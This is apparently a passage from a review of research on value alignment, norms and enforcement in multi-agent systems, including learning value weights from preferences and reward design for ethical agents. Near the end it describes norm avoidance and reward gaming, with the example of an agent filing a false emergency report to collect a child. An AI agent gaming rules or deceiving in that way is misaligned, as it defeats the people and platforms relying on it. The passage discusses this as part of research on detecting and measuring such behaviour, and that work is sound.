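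They measure how well a community's behaviour aligns with its idea of fairness by multiplying the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, adding up the results and dividing by the number of properties. In their example, proportionate requests have an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while equal division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9:

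(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

Even if the community satisfied both properties perfectly, it would score only 0.75, the properties' average importance. The score therefore mixes how fair the community is with how much it cares about fairness. Dividing by the total importance instead would give 0.63 in the example and 1 for perfect satisfaction.

The formula for proportionate requests has a more serious problem. Osman and d'Inverno intend it to discourage people from asking more often than they offer, but it requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with the ratio. If the highest possible ratio is 10, someone who asks ten times and offers once gets the top score of 1, and someone who asks once and offers ten times gets −0.9. This is probably a slip, but a program that used the formula would reward the greedy members whom the single mothers wanted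 to discourage.

The users are unlikely to catch such a slip, because Osman and d'Inverno expect them to agree on the abstract concepts while engineers write the properties. The taxonomy makes the engineers' choices easier to discuss, but the engineers still decide how to measure fairness.

### Learning meanings and weights

An alternative is to learn the formulas from people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two unknowns. One is the grounding, or what each value means in a particular setting. The other is an agent's value system, represented by the weights it gives to the values.

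One example is a choice between two car routes. All the scores are negative because they represent costs, and a higher score is better.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| **City route** | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| **Highway** | −2.1 | −1.2 |

An agent that gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 scores the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so it takes the highway even though the city route is faster. A method that considered only the most important value, efficiency, would choose the city route.

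"Twice the weight" means little without the units. If time were measured in units one tenth as large, the efficiency scores would be −18 and −21, and the same weights would favour the city route, with a total of −38 against −43.2 for the other route.

The method starts from a list of relevant values and assumes that everyone in the society understands them in roughly the same way. It then proceeds in two stages.

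In the first, experts compare pairs of trajectories (here, whole journeys) by one value at a time. They give a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first journey, τ, is than the second, τ′:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

where A is a journey's score for the value. If the two are equally good, y is 0.5. For sustainability, comparing the highway with the city route gives 0.69, and for efficiency it gives 0.43. A neural network starts with arbitrary scores, calculates the y that they imply for each pair, and adjusts the scores to bring its answers closer to the experts'. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the journeys and the network fits the answers perfectly, its scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect any comparison.

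The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. The program starts with an estimate of the agent's weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this hypothetical agent and the real one take each action in each state, then changes the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the two behave alike.

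### One choice, two explanations

If we learn everything from behaviour instead of asking experts, the same choice can have more than one explanation. Suppose a traveller takes the highway. The table gives two explanations for this choice, with each difference calculated as the highway's score minus the city route's.

| | Efficiency weight | Sustainability weight | Efficiency difference | Sustainability difference | Weighted total |
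|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cares more about efficiency** | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| **Cares more about sustainability** | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Both totals are positive, so both explanations predict the highway. They differ on which value matters more to the traveller because they differ on how much more sustainable the highway is. This is an identifiability problem, meaning the data do not single out one explanation.

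Even if we knew that the sustainability difference was 0.8, we could infer little about the weights from one choice, because the traveller would take the highway with any sustainability weight above 0.27. Observing more choices, with different trade-offs between time and fuel, would narrow this range.

But if the second explanation in the table halves the sustainability scores of all routes, observing more choices cannot distinguish it from the first. Its weighted total for each route is then the first explanation's total divided by 1.4, so both predict the same result for any choice the traveller could make.

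The highway is the more sustainable route under both explanations, so asking which route is more sustainable doesn't help distinguish them. They differ in how much more sustainable it is, with the first implying a y of 0.69 and the second 0.60. This is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for numbers in the first stage. When precise comparisons are unavailable, they suggest having people rate each journey on a scale and using the difference between the ratings.

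These ratings have to mean the same thing for every value. Suppose someone uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 for sustainability but rates every journey's efficiency between 4 and 6. The differences in efficiency will look small, so the program will have to give efficiency a large weight to explain the person's choices. Someone who makes the same choices but spreads out the efficiency ratings will seem to care less about efficiency. The learning method therefore still depends on finding a common scale for different values, which is difficult.

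However, choices can sometimes reveal what a value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, by members of the same team, gives an example with two values and three options. The first is best on one value and worst on the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is in between on both.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First option** | 1 | 0 |
| **Second option** | 0 | 1 |
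| **Third option, grounding A** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Third option, grounding B** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both groundings fit the rankings for each value. But suppose an agent likes the first option best and the third least. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, grounding A scores the options 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which matches the agent's preferences. Under grounding B, the third option's score is always a weighted average of the other two, so it can never be the lowest. The agent's choices therefore rule out grounding B, which no ranking by a single value could do.

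### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their two-stage method on simulated agents whose weights they knew. In one test, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The simulation has 1,200 states, and the program received 10,000 comparisons for each value.

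The learned grounding ordered random pairs of trajectories correctly about 99 per cent of the time. The program then recovered the weights of six kinds of firefighter almost exactly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601.

The data were unusually good, though. The comparisons came from the true formulas, not from people, and the second stage used the exact frequencies of the agents' actions, calculated from their actual policies. With real people, that stage would have to estimate those frequencies from a limited record of what they did.

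The other test simulates drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. They care about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The program learned the grounding almost perfectly and predicted the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs in the right order |
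|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The drivers in the first two rows don't care about sustainability at all, but the program infers that they do. On this map, the roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry tends to choose the same roads as one who wants to protect the environment.

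The mistake is harmless for predicting routes on the same map. But if the city built a slower road that saved fuel, a planner who relied on the learned weights would overestimate how many drivers would use it. Fixing this requires data on drivers choosing between routes where saving time and saving fuel conflict. Better ratings would not help, because the program's definition of each value is already correct.

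### Finding groups among train passengers

A society may contain groups with different value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* looks for such groups in data from Switzerland, where 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

The program learns one grounding for everybody and a set of weights for each group. It alternates between two steps:

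1. It puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's choices.
2. It adjusts each group's weights to fit its members better, and adjusts the grounding as well.

These steps can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the program keeps several solutions in memory and occasionally makes random changes, such as adding or removing a group. It prioritizes the grounding by increasing a penalty whenever the scores fit a value's comparisons worse than they have before.

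To compare solutions, the researchers use two measures. Representativeness is the proportion of a person's choices that the group's weights predict, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the proportion of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly the same. The program looks for a high value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

With a single group, the weights predicted 80.7 per cent of choices. Two groups raised this only to 81.5 per cent, although they had the best ratio. The researchers preferred three groups, which reached 84.5 per cent. The program always used as many groups as they allowed, so the number of groups was partly their own judgement. These are the averages over ten runs:

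| Main value | People | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comfort** | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| **Time** | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| **Cost** | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, but the groups partly reflect their reasons. Business travellers make up 23 per cent of the group that values time, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. Shoppers make up 16 per cent of the group that values cost, compared with 8 per cent overall, but in a group of 38 that is only about six people instead of three.

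It is less clear that most of the passengers care mainly about comfort. The researchers, not the passengers, defined comfort, and they counted a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28 per cent of cases neither journey was better on both, so the program could score either one as more comfortable. It also had access to prices and travel times, so in those cases its "comfort" score may have measured whatever best predicted people's choices. The researchers suspect something like this happened when they allowed only one group, because comfort then received a weight of 0.99.

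Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards would prevent choices from changing what comfort means. When the researchers tried this with a single group, the weights predicted 75 per cent of choices, compared with 80.7 per cent when the program learned both together. The gain from learning both together may come partly from a more accurate definition of comfort and partly from distorting that definition to fit the choices.

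The researchers also tried a model without values. It learned from everyone's choices to give each journey a single score, much as developers of language models use human feedback to train a model that scores answers. This model predicted 96.4 per cent of choices, far more than the three groups did, but its internal scores matched the meanings of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort no better than chance.

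That result makes it harder to conclude that the society contains three groups, since one score for everyone predicts choices better. Perhaps people differ less than the groups suggest, and their shared preferences are too complicated for a weighted sum of three values. The model may also have memorised some of the choices. Each person compared different pairs of journeys, so the model never had to fit opposite choices by two people between the same two trains.

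### Asking questions during learning

Choosing a train is a single decision, but a firefighter makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the search for groups to such series of decisions. Here the program also learns a policy for each group, which is a rule for choosing actions according to the group's values.

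An agent that maximises the learned scores may reach situations that a fixed set of comparisons did not cover, where the scores can be badly wrong. The new program therefore collects more comparisons as it learns. It picks trajectories from its current policies and asks randomly selected agents which they prefer overall and which is better by each value. It then updates the groups, the grounding and the policies.

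The researchers compared this program with their earlier one, which learns from a fixed set, and with an existing method called PbMORL, which also asks questions but does not look for groups. They used a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, with 15 agents and five value systems, and a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 value systems. The drivers' values were achievement (reaching the destination), pedestrian safety and comfort. The table shows how many of the agents' preferences each program predicted in comparisons it had not seen, averaged over ten runs.

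| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed comparisons** | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| **PbMORL** | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| **Questions and groups** | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The difference between the programs is much greater when the agents act on what they have learned. With fixed comparisons, the firefighters' policies had a hypervolume of 0, meaning that they covered none of the space of good outcomes, even though the program predicted over 90 per cent of the agents' preferences. With questions and groups, the hypervolume was 39.0, close to the 40.5 of policies trained on the true values.

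The new program found four or five groups of firefighters, which is close to the true number, but only four to six groups of drivers instead of 14. It also sometimes learned two value systems that led to the same policy, so it would treat two groups of people identically even though they would express different preferences.

All the answers came from simulated agents, which do not get tired of questions or give contradictory answers. The researchers acknowledge that the program must work with fewer questions before it can be used with people.

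### What people say about their choices

All three learning methods begin with a list of values that somebody has to find. Liscio and colleagues call this wider task value inference and divide it into three steps. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it, the first is to identify the values relevant to a decision, for instance by talking with the people affected or classifying what they write. The next is to estimate how much each person cares about those values, using their choices, their texts or further conversations. The last is to combine the results for the group.

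However, value inference does not provide the grounding, so in an energy consultation like the Dutch one, someone still has to work out how far each policy serves each value.

Written reasons can resolve some of the ambiguity in choices. On the Shanghai map, a driver in a hurry and one who wants to save fuel may take the same road but would give different reasons. One sentence could correct a weight that thousands of observed journeys would leave wrong. But a reason like "because it uses less fuel" would not determine the scale, since it leaves out how much fuel the road saves and how much that matters compared with ten minutes of the driver's time.

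The reasons people give for their choices may also be inaccurate. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions and feelings, not from deliberate reasoning about values. If he is right, a driver who chose a road because it was fast may sincerely say they chose it for the environment. When a person's stated reasons and choices imply different weights for their values, the system's designer has to decide which to rely on.

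## Do the results hold for agents that learn or break norms?

Taken literally, the founding model does not let agents break norms, and the tax society fixes in advance which agents evade. People on a real platform can see what happens to evaders and change their minds about evading.

In their 2023 proposal, Montes and colleagues describe norms as using rewards and punishments to make some transitions more probable than others, and they want agents to decide for themselves when to follow a norm and when to break it. They ran no experiments, but their description fits the 2022 alignment formula, which weights paths by their probability. The formula can treat a violation as one more path, and the designer has to estimate how often agents will take it.

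### When does a sanction deter?

The simplest estimate assumes that agents are selfish. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, model an agent that breaks a norm whenever it expects more reward from breaking it than from complying. As with the fines in the prisoner's dilemma, the norm deters the agent if

q × F > g

where q is again the probability of detection and F the loss if detected, while g is the gain from an undetected violation.

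*Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a driver who can park on the way home either legally, for 20 points, or illegally, for 50 points if nobody notices and −100 if a warden does. An undetected violation earns the driver 30 points more than parking legally, while detection lowers the payoff from illegal parking by 150, from 50 to −100. The norm therefore deters the driver once the probability of detection, q, is greater than 30/150, or 0.2. Both parking places are equally far from the start and from home, so driving distance doesn't affect the choice.

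If all drivers are like this one, they all park illegally at q = 0.19 and none do at q = 0.21, so a small change in enforcement can completely change the norm's effect. The designer also has to know how much the violation is worth to the drivers. Suppose the platform sets q at 0.25 to be safe, but the illegal space is really worth 70 points. The gain is then 50 and the loss 170, so the threshold rises to 0.29 and the drivers all park illegally.

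*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) builds imperfect detection of norm violations into a general model. A Markov decision process is a transition system in which states carry rewards and each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. The paper's version adds obligations and prohibitions, along with the probability that the enforcer detects a violation. These norms either penalise an agent for being in certain states or make those states inaccessible.

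The simulation includes agents that always comply and agents that are self-interested, and it varies the penalties and the chance of detection. This makes it possible to measure how much an agent loses by complying. In the parking example, a self-interested driver facing a detection probability of 0.1 expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 points from parking illegally. A driver who always complies gets 20 points, which is 15 fewer.

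Enforcement also has a cost for the host. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated ten agents travelling along one-way lanes. The enforcer fined any agent it caught going the wrong way and turned it round. Fines exceeded enforcement costs by the most when the enforcer detected only 3 per cent of violations. They warn that such lax enforcement may let agents get in each other's way. A host that relies on fines for income earns nothing from a norm that everybody obeys, so the most profitable level of enforcement may be far from the best aligned.

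### What if every taxpayer could evade?

No system in Montes and Sierra's family of tax norms can meet the deterrence condition, because none can make evasion cost more, on average, than paying. The table shows what an agent in the richest group, starting with 90, can expect after one step if everyone else behaves as in the earlier one-step example.

| | Equality norms | Fairness norms |
|---|---|---|
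| **Pays its tax** | 76 | 44 |
| **Tries to evade (average)** | 83 | 62 |

Under the equality norms, evasion is also profitable in the long run, since most of the evaders finished among the richest agents. If all 200 agents noticed this and evaded, the authority would collect tax only from those it caught at each step. By a rough calculation, the equality score would fall from 0.95 to about 0.6, which is still better than the baseline of 0.34. But luck would play a large part in who became rich.

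The result for fairness depends on how far ahead the agents look. An agent that looks one step ahead evades, as the table shows. But over ten steps, nearly all the evaders fell into the poorest group, so an agent that plans that far ahead would probably pay.

If all the agents are short-sighted and evade taxes, the poorest group contains exactly a fifth of the evaders, and the fairness score is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 whatever the norms are. If all are far-sighted and pay, there are no evaders, and the formula divides zero by zero. The reported score of 0.93 therefore depends on having a small, fixed group of evaders. A tax code that deterred all evasion would have no fairness score, although many people would consider that the fairest outcome.

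### Learning how strict the enforcer is

The calculations so far assume that agents know the probability of detection. The drivers in the experiment by Li and colleagues know neither this probability nor which space is illegal. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that have earned the most reward. The drivers found illegal parking more rewarding when enforcement was lax, and less so as it became stricter.

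A driver who learns this way has to break the norm to find out whether it deters. Suppose q is 0.3, which is high enough to deter a driver who knows it. A driver who parks illegally five times still has a 17 per cent chance of never being caught, and might conclude that the norm is not enforced. The drivers also make a random move 10 per cent of the time to keep discovering new options, so some violations continue even after they have learned to comply.

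A norm's score therefore depends on when the designer measures it. An average that covers the learning period includes violations that a later sample would not. For parking, the later sample may be more useful. On uHelp, nobody would let strangers learn by trial and error whether they are allowed to collect a child, so a norm about this has to be regimented.

Learning also makes agents slow to notice changes in enforcement. A driver who has learned to avoid the illegal space rarely visits it, so they find out little about whether the wardens still patrol. Li and colleagues point out that a host can keep its level of enforcement secret and exploit this delay to spend less on monitoring. Two platforms with the same rules and enforcement today could get different alignment scores because one used to be stricter.

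### Designing an environment that rewards ethical behaviour

A designer can work out how large sanctions and rewards must be, instead of predicting how agents will respond to given sanctions. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) works out these sizes for a single learning agent.

They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a function that scores actions, not states, from −1 to 1 for how far they promote the value. An agent behaves ethically if it breaks none of the norms and otherwise acts in the most praiseworthy way possible. The designer turns the value into a reward with two parts. R_N subtracts 1 for each norm the agent breaks, and R_E adds the score of any praiseworthy action. The agent then learns from

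R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

where R₀ is the reward for its own goal and w is the weight of the ethical reward.

Their example again involves garbage, this time on an agent's way to work, where throwing it aside may hit another pedestrian, which a norm forbids. Taking it to a bin is praiseworthy but slower. The agent gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that, and rewards count for less the later they come. Three policies can be optimal, depending on the weight:

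| Policy | Own goal | Ethical reward | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the pedestrian** | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| **Obey the norm, but do not always use the bin** | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| **Always use the bin** | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from comparing the two most ethical policies. Always using the bin is better when 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, that is, when w > 0.84/0.12 = 7.

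Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy is available. Above it, every optimal policy is ethical and serves the agent's own goal as well as any ethical policy can. They tested this using Q-learning, a standard learning method, with a weight of 7.1. The agent's results settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes, and it learned to take the garbage to the bin.

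The guarantee holds only for an agent that finds the optimal policy. With w = 7.1, just above the threshold, always using the bin has a value of 2.294 and merely obeying the norm has a value of 2.282, a difference of about half a per cent. An agent that learned a nearly optimal policy could easily end up merely obeying the norm. A weight of 20 would widen the gap to 5.39 against 3.83, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works, to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original.

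The guarantee also doesn't hold if no ethical policy exists. Suppose the only way to the bin is across a lawn that another norm forbids walking on. The agent would lose 1 point for breaking that norm and earn 1 for using the bin, so it could gain on one part of the value only by losing on the other.

### Can the host of an open platform do the same?

To calculate the threshold, the designer needs to know R₀, and the host of an open platform usually doesn't know what its visitors want or how badly they want it. Suppose an agent arrives that cares twice as much about getting to work, so the figures for its own goal double. With w still at 7.1, the three policies are worth:

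- **Ignore the pedestrian:** 9.34 − 3.55 = 5.79
- **Obey the norm:** 2.86 + 0.85 = 3.71
- **Always use the bin:** 1.18 + 1.70 = 2.88

The second agent throws garbage at people under the same weight that made the first agent exemplary. The host could choose a much higher weight to be safe, but it would then have to give larger bonuses than most agents need, and it could never be certain that the weight was high enough for every agent.

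The example also assumes that the host notices every violation and every good deed. If it noticed only half of each, the weight would have to exceed 14, for the same reason that a fine has to be larger when detection is less likely.

The other pedestrian follows a fixed programme, so the result does not cover several agents learning at once. In that case, each agent's best policy could depend on what the others were learning, and the designer would again have to ask which equilibrium they would reach.

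Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the method to several values. In their example, the values for a self-driving car are safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). The car learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks the three. A host using this method would first need to settle its users' disagreements about that ranking.

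### An adviser that knows the exceptions

A fixed penalty treats every breach of a norm alike, but many norms have exceptions. A taxi that is normally forbidden to speed might be allowed to when taking a patient to hospital, except near a school. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a complete system for training agents under such norms.

Norms in this system are explicit obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Stakeholders, who may disagree, provide arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. One argument can defeat another, as the hospital trip defeats the ban on speeding and the school defeats that exception. A program uses all the arguments to work out which norms apply and whether the agent has broken any of them. The agent learns how to behave from these verdicts and the reward for its task. It has to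 learn to comply, because the system doesn't prevent it from breaking norms.

Writing all the arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. He compared its accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several datasets. He also tracked the agents' rewards and violations while they trained in simulated taxi environments. One version of the agent chooses actions lexicographically, so it uses a less important criterion only to break ties on a more important one. Putting compliance first would avoid having to find the right weight, but it requires control over how the agent chooses, which the host of an open platform lacks.

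An agent can game norms without violating them, so counting violations is not enough to measure alignment. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It resembles the way agents sometimes collect a reward without doing what the designer wanted. An agent can avoid a norm, for example, by creating a situation where it no longer applies. Suppose uHelp allowed only people with credentials to collect a child, except in an emergency. A stranger's agent could report a false emergency and collect the child without breaking the credentials rule.

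Avoidance can be hard to tell from innocent behaviour. For example, a parent's agent that reports a real emergency also lifts the credentials rule, but it has a good reason to. Alcaraz's tests vary whether the agent itself or something outside it defeats the norm, whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying fully, and whether it has another goal that it can reach only by defeating the norm.

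Scoring outcomes has an advantage over counting violations here. If the state records who collected the child, a semantics function for safety gives a low score whether the stranger broke the rule or got round it. But the simulation has to include agents capable of finding the loophole. Agents that choose at random, like those in the 2019 experiment, might rarely find it, while agents that learn from rewards would look for any action that earns them more. A norm that scores well in a simulation with simple agents could therefore score badly on a platform with more capable ones.

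### Agents built on language models

Many of the agents now joining platforms are built on large language models, which can read a rule and reason about it in words. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 200 publications about the values, uses and evaluation of these agents, but found few studies that specifically addressed alignment in systems with several of them. They argue that alignment in such systems depends on how the agents interact and how the system organises them, as well as on the individual models. The Barcelona group studies norms for a similar reason, although Zeng and colleagues leave out the values of individuals, which the 2019 definition includes.

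Sierra and colleagues, and later Montes and Sierra, computed alignment for much simpler agents, so their results give no direct evidence of how well a norm would score with language-model agents.

The definitions allow such a test because they require only a sample of paths, however the agents choose their actions. A researcher could explain the prisoner's dilemma to two language-model agents, tell them that the platform fines defection, and record what they do. A sample of 500 ten-round games would require 10,000 decisions, and measuring relative alignment would require another 10,000 without the fine. Distinguishing between norms with similar scores would require larger samples, because with 500 games per norm, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 0.06.

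The researcher would also have to decide what counts as the same norm. For a program that maximises points, a fine of 4 points is fully described by its size and the chance of detection. A language model reads the rule as text, so "defection costs 4 points" and "please do not defect, or you will lose 4 points" could lead to different behaviour. The designer would then have to fix the wording as another parameter, and the score would apply only to the models tested. If a company replaced the model behind its agent, the platform would have to measure the alignment of its norms again, even if the norms stayed the same.
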